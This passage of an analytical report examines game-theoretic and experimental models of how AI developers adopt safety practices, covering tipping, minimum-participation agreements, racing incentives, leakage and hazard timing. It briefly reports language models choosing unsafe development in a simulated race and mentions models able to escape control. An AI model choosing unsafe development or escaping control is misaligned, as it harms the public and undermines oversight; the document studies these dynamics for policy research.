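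One firm's adoption can be enough to lead others to adopt if that firm is the main source of danger. Heal and Kunreuther consider three computers, two of which each have a 10 percent chance of catching a virus and passing it on, while the third has a 50 percent chance. An infection causes a loss of 1,000, and protecting either of the safer computers costs 85. While the most dangerous computer is unprotected, the owners of the other two would each pay at most 45 for protection. Once it is protected, they would pay up to 90, so both adopt. If protection cost one of them 95, that owner would wait until the other had adopted, when it would be worth paying up to 100. Heal and Kunreuther call this *cascading*.

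When each firm endangers all its neighbours equally, as in this network, the smallest coalition that can tip the rest into adopting consists of the firms that do the most harm to others. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) add, in *Modeling interdependent risks*, that using this coalition is also the cheapest way to tip the rest.

For AI, this suggests that adoption has to start with the leader. In the earlier example of a leader with 70 percent of the hazard and two equal followers, a follower that adopts first lowers the risk from 75 percent by only 5 points. If the leader has already adopted, the first follower to join lowers the risk by 12 points and the second by 15. If the practice costs 10 percent of the loss, the followers would therefore adopt it after the leader did, but not before. The leader has good reason to adopt at that cost, because doing so lowers the risk by 35 points. But the leader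 may also have the most to lose commercially, and if its costs are too high, neither follower in this example would adopt first.

### Agreements that begin at a minimum size

A *minimum-participation clause* removes the danger of going first, because signatories have no obligations until enough others have signed. The economist Scott Barrett has studied how these clauses can help countries coordinate on environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals required ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The consumption requirement measured coverage and prevented the treaty from taking effect with many countries that used very little of the chemicals.

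In the five-firm example, the best minimum number of signatories is three. A firm that signs pays nothing unless at least two others also sign. Once three have signed, each pays 12 for protection worth 12.8 to it, and the remaining two firms have even more reason to join. A minimum of two would also lead to full adoption, but the first two signatories would make a small loss until a third signed.

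Setting the minimum too high gives reluctant parties a veto. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the treaty could not reach its required share of emissions without Russia, which gave Russia considerable bargaining power. A lower minimum also guards against the honest errors behind the unilateralist's curse. If five companies each have the same 16 percent chance of error as before, an agreement that needs all five fails 58 percent of the time, while one that needs any three fails about 3 percent of the time.

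A high minimum does have an advantage, because it can give every firm a reason to sign. When the cost is 30 and the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, a clause that requires all five to sign makes every signature decisive. Each firm then chooses between paying 30 with everyone else and losing 67 with everyone else. This works only if the agreement actually ends when one party leaves. The companies could also write their own conditional pledges, and they would face the same choice of minimum.

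Early adopters can also make a later law easier to pass. They have already paid for the practice, so a law would cost them little and would remove the advantage of rivals that have not paid. They can also show regulators what the practice costs and how to check that a company follows it. Kunreuther and Heal see a good case for regulation when firms would all gain from adopting together but each expects the others to hold out. A trade association could also enforce some practices. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could require baggage checks and let members refuse transfers from airlines that did not comply. But early adoption could also delay a law if legislators took it as evidence that companies were managing well enough without one.

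### Races between safe and unsafe developers

The interdependent security models leave out the prize for finishing first, which is central to *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In its model, teams race through a number of development steps towards a large prize, B. A SAFE team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE team skips them and moves at speed s, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. The model is *evolutionary*, meaning that teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more and don't have to calculate the best choice.

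When the prize is close and far larger than any income along the way, four payoffs determine the boundaries. Here r is the probability that an UNSAFE team suffers the setback, and gains are per unit of time, so finishing s times faster multiplies them by s.

- Two SAFE teams share the prize and get B/2 each.
- Two UNSAFE teams get (1 - r)sB/2 each.
- If one of each kind meet, the UNSAFE team gets (1 - r)sB and the SAFE team gets almost nothing.

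Two SAFE teams do better than two UNSAFE teams when r > 1 - 1/s. Han and colleagues find which strategy imitation favours by adding up what each earns against a SAFE opponent and against an UNSAFE one. SAFE earns B/2 in total and UNSAFE earns 3(1 - r)sB/2, so imitation favours SAFE only when r > 1 - 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes a team 50 percent faster, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the setback is likely enough for safe behaviour to spread without help. Below 0.33, teams earn more by being unsafe and tend to skip precautions. Between the two, the teams would earn more if all of them were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation. This middle zone widens with more competitors, because at least one of them is more likely to be unsafe and win. The upper boundary rises to 0.88 with three teams and 0.94 with five, while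 the lower one stays at 0.33.

The model includes a conditional strategy, which starts out safe and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round. This strategy doesn't change the boundaries when the prize is close. In a long race, where regular income matters more than the final prize, the speed advantage has little effect on the outcome, and the chance that outsiders discover unsafe work becomes important. Teams can even be more cautious than would be best for them as a group.

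These zones are a poor guide to how much catastrophic risk a society should accept, because the calculation counts only the teams' earnings. A setback with a 30 percent chance of killing bystanders would fall in the zone where Han and colleagues see no need for regulation. They also test a version in which the setback hurts SAFE rivals, and find little change when the prize is close. But in this model, a SAFE team that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. A real company that fell behind would still have its staff, its customers and its owners' lives to protect, so it should be more willing to support common precautions than the model implies.

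In Han and colleagues' model, every team can meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same race on networks in which teams compete with their neighbours and copy them. On a regular grid, where every team has the same number of neighbours, very little changes. On *scale-free* networks, where a few hubs have many links and most teams have few, unsafe behaviour becomes less common and the zone where regulation is needed shrinks, though it does not disappear.

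Hubs are responsible for much of this effect. When the prize is close, they tend towards safety, and their neighbours copy them because hubs earn so much. Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some teams permanently safe, starting with the best connected. A small number of these committed hubs moves many other teams towards safety, much as a tipping set does. But the benefit of the network nearly vanishes when the simulation divides each team's earnings by its number of links, which might be realistic if every competitive relationship were costly to maintain. The simulations also involve between 100 and about 1,000 teams, so they may be informative about a broad industry of firms that build on AI, but less so about three frontier companies that all compete with one another, since none of them is a hub.

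### When adoption unravels

The case for tipping assumes that adopting becomes more attractive relative to holding out as more firms adopt. *Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) identifies this property, called *increasing differences*, as one that makes tipping possible. Interdependent security has it because each new adopter removes a danger that could have made everyone else's protection pointless. A race can work in the opposite direction, because the more rivals accept a restriction that slows them down, the more a company might gain by ignoring it.

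Adding this temptation to the five-firm example shows how much it can matter. Suppose adoption costs 12 in itself, and that a firm also gives up the chance to take business from each rival that has adopted. The last two columns value that business at 1 and at 3 per rival:

| Other firms that have adopted | Most a firm would pay | Cost with no temptation | Cost with a temptation of 1 per adopter | Cost with a temptation of 3 per adopter |
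|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 10.2 | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| 3 | 16.0 | 12 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 12 | 16 | 24 |

With a temptation of 1 per adopter, tipping still works but takes three committed firms instead of two. With a temptation of 3, the cost is above the limit in every row. Even if all five firms began as adopters, one would leave because 24 is more than 20. Another would then leave because 21 is more than 16, and the rest would follow. The largest gap between the two columns is 5.2, so a fine slightly above that for holding out would reverse this at every stage.

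The payoffs that Han and colleagues use in the race model imply a similar threshold. A team facing a SAFE rival does better by staying safe only if r > 1 - 1/(2s), which is 0.67 when s is 1.5. This splits the middle zone in two. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a team would stay safe if it could count on its rival to do the same, so credible commitments could help. Between 0.33 and 0.67, a team gains by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so the rival's good example would not change its choice.

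Which pattern applies depends on the practice. Closer monitoring of models already in use may slow a company very little, so its rivals gain little by refusing to do it, and a few early adopters could plausibly lead the rest to adopt it. If a company slows its development, its rivals have much more to gain by not following, and the next section discusses how much they would speed up in response. For such practices, it would be unwise to rely on tipping without a common rule to back it up.

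Adoption can also stall when a practice protects the adopter from other people's failures, as a vaccine does. Kunreuther and Heal note that nobody has a reason to get vaccinated if everyone else has been and the disease can come only from other people. Even if everyone is identical, some people therefore adopt and others rely on them. The same could happen with defences against a harm that spreads between AI systems. Suppose that R0 is 3, efficacy is 90 percent, an outbreak is certain to start, and protecting a system costs 20 percent of the loss from having it affected. Owners would keep adopting until an unprotected system's chance of being affected fell to 22 percent. That happens at about 69 percent coverage, just short of the 74 percent needed to stop the spread.

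## How other developers respond to partial adoption

Non-adopters may change their behaviour when a rival adopts a practice, although the additive rule assumes they carry on as before. A non-adopter might speed up to take the lead the adopter has given up, or slow down because it no longer has to work so hard to stay ahead. It might win over customers who want the most capable model and hire researchers who want to work on it. It might also use the adopter's published research to make its own systems safer.

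One number can summarise the net effect. Let *leakage*, written ℓ, be the hazard that adoption adds at the non-adopters, as a fraction of the hazard it removes at the adopters. With coverage c, the additive formula becomes

H = H₀ [1 - (1 - ℓ) e c]

so leakage of 50 percent does as much harm as halving the practice's efficacy. Leakage is negative if the non-adopters become safer too. In the running example, the remaining risk is:

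| Leakage | One adopter, starting from 75% | Two adopters, starting from 75% | One adopter, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| -25% | 58.0% | 29.3% | 16.5% |
| 0 | 62.1% | 42.6% | 18.2% |
| 25% | 65.8% | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 69.2% | 62.1% | 21.7% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

If leakage (ℓ) is above 100 percent, partial adoption makes a catastrophe more likely. Once all three developers adopt, the hazard has nowhere to leak, and the risk is 12.9 percent as before. Leakage therefore makes the last developer's adoption even more valuable. Estimates of ℓ have to come from models of races and from experiments, which give conflicting results on whether it is positive or negative.

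### The race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that much of the later work starts from, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster.

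Every team gets 0 in a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 - m, where m is the *enmity* between teams. If m is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and if m is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s - Δ, for a payoff of about s - Δ, or stay behind for a payoff of (1 - m)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/m, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is larger than m. With m at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster.

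More teams increase the risk because they reduce the average lead, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams. If μ and m are both 1, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five.

More information can also increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues consider n teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A small increase in safety, δ, is then worth δ/n to a team, because the team wins one time in n. The increase also lowers the team's chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning is worth ms more than losing, where s is the level of safety. The two effects balance at s = μ/(mn), or at full safety (s = 1) if μ/(mn) is above 1.

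With three teams and both parameters at 1, the risk is 67 percent without information and 75 percent with it. If μ is 3, so that differences in capability matter more, the risk is zero without information and 40 percent with it. Teams that know they are nearly equal in capability cut safety sharply, while teams without information all choose the same moderate or high level of safety. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* describes the increase in risk from information as surprising.

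The model can also include a leader that commits to full safety whatever the others do. With two teams and both parameters still at 1, the runner-up now wins the race, but it only has to undercut full safety by Δ, so the average risk falls from 67 to 33 percent.

With three teams, the runner-up also has to stay ahead of the third, so its safety equals the gap between them. On average, this gap is the same as the one between the leader and the runner-up, so the average risk stays at 75 percent and leakage is 100 percent. The risk can even rise in a particular race. If the capabilities are 1, 0.8 and 0.7, the leader's commitment raises the risk from 80 to 90 percent, because the two remaining teams are closer together than the leader and the runner-up are. The effect of a leader's restraint in this model therefore depends on how close the next two teams are to each other.

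Sharing the prize would reduce m and therefore the risk. Bova and colleagues study a *windfall clause*, under which the winner gives part of any enormous profits to good causes. If three teams pledged half the prize to causes they all valued as highly as their own profits, the average risk in this example would fall from 75 to 53 percent. Bova and colleagues propose a minimum-participation clause that requires every competitor to sign.

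### One company's restraint against a common rule

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single choice and only the winner can cause a disaster. In Gan's paper on racing, hazard builds up at every company over time. The paper is a single-author preprint with illustrative parameters, and Gan used an AI model to help derive and check the algebra. It is useful here because it compares one company's restraint with the same restraint under a rule that applies to all companies.

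The setting resembles the high case of the running example. Each company spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between serving customers and research that makes its models more capable. A company that comes through the period without a catastrophe keeps its ordinary value and may also win a prize for commercial leadership. Finishing earlier improves its odds of winning the prize. A company that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish at the same time wins 55 percent of the time.

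Let V be the *value of a month*, the amount by which one more month of delay for the whole industry lowers the cumulative hazard. If one of N companies finishes a month earlier than planned, three things change:

- Total hazard rises by V/N, because only that company has sped up.
- The company gains r, the monthly discount rate, by receiving its payoff sooner.
- It gains κ(N - 1)π/N through better odds of the prize. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

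A company keeps speeding up until the extra hazard equals the two gains. Setting them equal and multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N - 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the *racing hurdle*. With r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 plus 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A racing company therefore refuses to delay another month unless a one-month delay across the industry would lower H by at least 0.083.

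A common rule delays every company together, so no company's odds change and the full V counts. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25 percent a month. Racing companies use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research. The common rule that maximises their joint payoff nearly halts this research, cutting its share to 0.06 percent. It lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. A rule that could add no more than 12 months would cut the share to 7.7 percent and leave a risk of 47 percent.

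The share of the problem attributed to the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if it is done after each company has begun to count all the hazard it causes. The average is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent.

Gan then holds one company at a lower research share and lets its two rivals choose their best response:

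| Adopter's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one adopter | Risk under a common rule | Adopter's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

The last column is a further calculation from Gan's formulas. In the bottom row, the rivals cut research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of the one the common rule achieves.

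The result falls so far short mostly because only one company in three is covered, according to a separate calculation that is not in Gan's paper. If the rivals had not changed their behaviour, they would still have contributed two thirds of the original hazard, or 0.924, and the adopter would have contributed about 0.02. The risk would then have been about 61 percent, a reduction only 20 percent as large as the common rule's. The rivals' response lowers the risk by about another 4 points, so leakage is negative, at about minus 25 percent.

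The adopter's chance of the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent, and by Gan's payoff formula its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though it is much more likely to survive. If it instead cuts research only to 5 percent, its expected payoff falls by about 3 percent. Cutting research to 10 percent barely reduces the payoff and still lowers the risk by 7 points. On these numbers, a company that says it cannot slow down at all is probably exaggerating.

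A voluntary pledge by all three companies to follow the common rule would still not hold. Once research had fallen to 0.06 percent, another month of delay would lower H by only 0.0025. This is far below the racing hurdle, so each company would gain by speeding up again.

The model leaves out most of what could happen to the adopter's customers and staff. The adopter moves computing power from research to serving customers, but revenue from customers does not count towards its payoff. In practice, it could offer cheaper or more generous service for a while, then lose customers as its rivals' models improved. Its researchers might also leave for companies still training larger models, which would speed up those rivals and raise leakage, perhaps enough to outweigh the slowdown that Gan finds.

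The companies in the model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot react halfway through to a rival's pause. The fit to a 50 percent racing share fails if the period is shorter than about 13 months or the starting risk is below about 12 percent, so people who put the risk at 5 or 10 percent cannot use these numbers even as an illustration.

### When rivals speed up

The rivals' slowdown depends on the size of the prize. When one company holds back a little, the others slow down only if

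prize / ordinary value > N(N - 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. There are two opposing effects. With three companies, an adopter's restraint moves each rival's chance of winning from a third towards a half. A head start changes a company's chances most when they are close to even, which encourages the rivals to speed up. But a company that expects to win also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages it to slow down. The second effect is stronger if the prize is large.

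With three companies, rivals slow down in response to a small cut by one company only if the prize is more than three times a company's ordinary value. Gan's baseline is exactly three times, so rivals do not react at first to a small cut, though they slow down after a larger one. With two companies the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. The threshold rises to eight with four companies and 15 with five, so a modest step by one company is more likely to make the others speed up in a crowded industry.

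Adding companies also makes each of them race harder. In Gan's calibration, two companies devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research and face a 53 percent risk. Four companies devote 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own hazard, the incentive to race for the prize peaks at three companies and then declines, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

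Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have a related result. As Gan describes it, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. So if adopting safety practices slows one company and leads its staff or investors to found another, the industry might become less careful even with no change in total resources.

### Safety research that rivals can use

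A company can lower its rivals' hazard by publishing safety research, but the rivals may respond by moving faster. Gan calculates what happens if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive at every company. If the companies kept spending the same share of their computing power on capability research, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise that share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent.

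This *rebound* happens because better safety research leaves less danger for another month of delay to remove. Across the more productive cases that Gan tests, racing companies cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Devoting more computing power to safety produces a similar response. When every company uses 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, they all put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk is 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. An agreement on safety work that does not limit speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, leaves the incentive to race in place.

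Even so, most of the benefit remains after the rebound. Suppose one adopter in the running example publishes findings that make its two rivals' safety research 25 percent more productive. In a rough calculation with Gan's figures, each rival's cumulative hazard falls from 0.46 to 0.36 after it speeds up. The total risk is then about 54 percent, compared with 62 percent if the adopter had not published. This is equivalent to leakage of about minus 50 percent.

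The 25 percent figure is arbitrary, and rivals may ignore findings that would slow them down. A cheaper way to detect deception in a model would probably spread quickly, but a finding that larger models need six months of extra testing might not.

Gan considers an ideal case in which every company immediately publishes all its capability findings. No company can then get ahead, so none gains from trying to finish first. Each company's research also advances everyone's models, so it faces the whole industry's extra hazard rather than only its own share. The racing hurdle falls from Nr + κ(N - 1)π to r, and the companies choose the same overall pace as under a common rule.

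The result from Gan's model holds only if everyone publishes all their research immediately. A company that delays publication gains a temporary head start, and one that keeps its research private can use everyone else's findings without sharing its own. The model also leaves out the help that publication gives foreign rivals. If only one developer published its capability findings, it would mainly help the others move faster. Under partial adoption, publishing safety research is therefore a much better choice than publishing capability research.

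### Whether shared danger restrains rivals

Companies that would all suffer in a catastrophe might be expected to restrain each other. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this expectation is wrong once a race is under way. Two players can each deploy an AI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability p, and otherwise both players suffer a loss of D. If the first to deploy takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

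First: pV - (1 - p)D - I

Second: -(1 - p)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Being first is better whenever V exceeds I/p, however large D is. But a player expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds [I + (1 - p)D]/p. Tan calls the values between these two thresholds the *suicide region*, because players there deploy even though they expect to lose.

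For example, suppose p is 0.6, I is 10 and D is 200. A player deploys once V exceeds 17, although deployment is worth its expected cost only when V exceeds 150. Doubling the loss D to 400 raises the second threshold to 283 but leaves the first at 17. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region, the range of V between the two thresholds, without deterring any player from deploying.

This gets worse when a player believes it is safer than its rival. If a player thinks its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 50 percent, then going first avoids an expected loss of 20. This is more than the cost of 10, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive the *saviour premium*. An adopter with good safety practices could therefore persuade itself to race because it trusts those practices.

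Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, although their two firms also share the loss. Each firm can change its speed at any time, anywhere from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily at a fraction g of full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard that can rise with that firm's distance above it. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

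Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of behaving. Under *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. Under *pacing*, the leader may stop and wait while the follower catches up, and firms that are level near the safety threshold hold back so as not to run ahead of it. Which of these is stable depends on the hazard:

- At low hazard, racing is stable and pacing is not.
- At intermediate hazard, both are stable, so what the firms do depends on what they expect of each other.
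- At high hazard, pacing is stable and racing is not.

Pacing along the threshold is better for both firms than racing from it when the hazard is above (1 - g) times the growth rate of their profits at full speed. Suppose, for illustration, that racing would make both firms' profits grow by 5 percent a month and that g is 0.4. The cutoff is then 3 percent a month. In the running example, the average monthly hazard is above the cutoff in the high case, at 7.7 percent, and below it in the low case, at 1.6 percent. Racing can still be stable even when both firms would prefer to pace.

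The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what a rival does when a company holds back. In Tan's model, if a company waits, its rival deploys at once, with the same chance of disaster. Tan states that the rival's acceleration is the default and that the company cannot deter it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival sees the pause and may slow down to protect its own future profits.

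A small change to Tan's formula connects the two. Let w be the chance that the rival deploys anyway if a player waits, and suppose that otherwise neither deploys and both get zero. A player now deploys when

V > [I + (1 - w)(1 - p)D] / p

In the example above, the threshold is 17 if the rival is certain to deploy, 30 if w is 90 percent and 83 if w is 50 percent. Even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back almost doubles the prize needed to make a player deploy. The size of the catastrophe also matters again, because waiting has some chance of avoiding it. Tan's conclusion is reliable only when players are almost sure that their rival will not stop.

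It is far from obvious that AI companies are in that position. Fudenberg and Koh report in a second paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Both described a decision that depends on what the others do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although executives' conference remarks are weak evidence of how they would act.

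*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again, and that danger comes from developing new AI rather than from using existing AI. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, they can coordinate. If they find out too slowly, racing forever can become stable, in which case disaster is certain.

Trust also matters. If each firm thinks it too likely that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm has more reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Even faster detection makes early stopping stable again.

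This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases risk. But their teams learn how capable everyone is before making a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has kept to its restraint in time to respond. Evaluators inside companies would therefore help more by reporting whether a company had paused than by reporting how close its rivals were.

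A company's internal models may also be well ahead of the ones it has released. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models a case in which new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time. A longer hidden period lets a firm get further ahead before its rival reacts, which makes abandoning pacing more tempting. A practice that only outsiders with access can observe may therefore do little to restrain rivals unless the outsiders are allowed to tell those rivals about it.

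Published safety research also looks more helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Gan's. In Gan's model, better safety research leads companies to speed up because delay then removes less danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lets firms that pace themselves grow faster, so they give up less by holding back. If it raises g from 0.4 to 0.6, the cutoff in the example above falls from 3 to 2 percent a month, so pacing becomes attractive at lower levels of danger. Both effects could operate at once, and neither paper establishes which is larger.

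In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races to catch up, but this adds no danger because only the leader's development creates risk in the model. Waiting can also be valuable as a chance to learn, as Fudenberg and Koh note is the case in an earlier model of risky technology by Stafford and colleagues (2022). A leader has more reason to use its lead to wait if it expects to learn a lot from a few months' delay.

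### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company that chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the opponent did.

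Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a one-in-five chance each round of ending. The company in front won a prize, but could then lose everything it had earned. The chance of losing it was the fraction of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, the opponent's last move mattered more. When the pair was level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

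The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both participants had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowered a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Choosing Unsafe also moves participants forward faster, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that got them there.

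The link between a company's choice and its opponent's last move is mildly encouraging for partial adoption. If the link is causal, a company that behaves safely makes its rival more likely to do the same, which would mean negative leakage. But the adopter also falls behind, which may tempt it to give up. The experiment cannot test the point on which Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh, because a setback hurt only the company that suffered it.

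In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rates for seven models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Most models also varied much less from one game to the next than people did.

Pham and colleagues then ran races with three to five players. With no personality instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in every position. Pham and colleagues did not assign positions at random, so these differences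 may reflect earlier choices.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Its choices in the game changed when Pham and colleagues gave it the relevant arithmetic. These experiments are weak evidence of how a company's executives would behave, though they may be more relevant if companies let AI models make such decisions.

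In a better test of leakage, one randomly chosen player in each group of two to five would commit publicly to Safe for the whole race. Every player would lose if anyone's AI caused a disaster, and some groups would learn about each other's choices only after a delay. Comparing the uncommitted players with players in ordinary races would show directly whether one company's restraint makes the others more or less careful.

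## When the danger falls and how to weight adoption by time

So far, coverage has been a single number for the whole critical period. But companies adopt practices at different times, and some later drop them. The danger also probably varies from month to month, so a practice can be in force for most of the period and still be absent when most of the danger occurs.

### Weighting coverage by hazard

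Let h(t) be the unprotected hazard from all developers at time t, and let c(t) be coverage at that time. The hazard that remains is h(t)[1 - e c(t)]. Adding this up over the period gives

H = H₀ (1 - e C), where C = ∫ c(t) h(t) dt / ∫ h(t) dt

C is *time-weighted coverage*, an average in which each month counts in proportion to its hazard. It simply replaces c in the additive formula.

Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in roughly the last 3 months of an 18-month period. Suppose all three developers in the running example follow the practice for the first 15 months and then drop it. Time-weighted coverage is 25 percent, and the risk falls from 75 percent to only 65.8 percent. If they follow it only for the last 3 months, time-weighted coverage is 75 percent and the risk falls to 36.3 percent. If the initial risk is 25 percent instead, it falls to 20.0 percent in the first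 case and 8.9 percent in the second.

Counting months would give the wrong ranking here, because it treats adoption for the first 15 of 18 months as 83 percent coverage. A single company that kept the practice in force throughout would leave a risk of 62.1 percent, which is lower than if all three companies adopted it for only the first 15 months. Counting months would be right if the hazard were the same in every month. Adoption for the first 15 months would then leave a risk of 29 percent, and adoption for the last 3 would leave 69 percent.

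Gan's formulas also show how much late adoption costs. In this table, all three developers adopt in the month shown and keep the practice in force until the end:

| Month of adoption | Share of hazard already past | Risk left, starting from 75% | Risk left, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.9% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 6% | 19.2% | 4.3% |
| 12 | 11% | 24.5% | 5.7% |
| 15 | 25% | 36.3% | 8.9% |
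| 17 | 52% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| Never | 100% | 75% | 25% |

A nine-month delay adds about 6 points to the risk in the high case. Waiting from month 15 to month 17 adds another 18 points.

The hazard is so concentrated because two of Gan's assumptions multiply. The first is that each unit of capability gained is nine times as dangerous at the end of the period as at the start. The second is that development becomes 28 times as fast, because computing power grows and better models speed up research. The hazard therefore rises about 250-fold, from 0.5 percent a month to a rate that gives about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. Nearly half of the total hazard falls in the final month.

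Nobody has measured this profile. The hazard would be flatter if the first models able to escape control caused most of the trouble, or if companies learned quickly from early incidents. Someone deciding when a practice matters most should therefore try several profiles, including one with a constant hazard.

### Safety work with lasting benefits

The calculation above holds the hazard profile fixed, so a practice in force in month 5 lowers the hazard only in month 5. This assumption is reasonable for monitoring, which protects people only while somebody is doing it. It fits safety research poorly, because a method for detecting deception that researchers find in month 5 may still work on the models of month 17.

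Gan therefore treats safety knowledge as a stock, S, that multiplies the hazard by exp(-S). Adding 0.69 to the stock halves the hazard of every later model. In the baseline, a company spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, which adds 0.086 to the stock each month. Each month's addition cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. After a year, later hazard is 36 percent of what it would have been without the added knowledge.

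Suppose all three companies raise that share from 5 to 20 percent, taking the computing power from customers so that development doesn't slow. Because the research has diminishing returns in Gan's model, they learn only 1.5 times as fast. If they do this for the first 15 months, the risk falls from 75 to about 53 percent. If they do it for the last 3 months, the risk falls only to about 73 percent. For research, the early months are worth far more than the late ones, the opposite of monitoring.

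Monitoring reduces the hazard only in the month it is done, while research reduces all the hazard still to come. By month 15, the extra research has cut the hazard of later models by almost half, and this reduction lasts after the extra research stops. A government with a limited budget might therefore pay for safety research immediately and prepare close monitoring for the end of the period.

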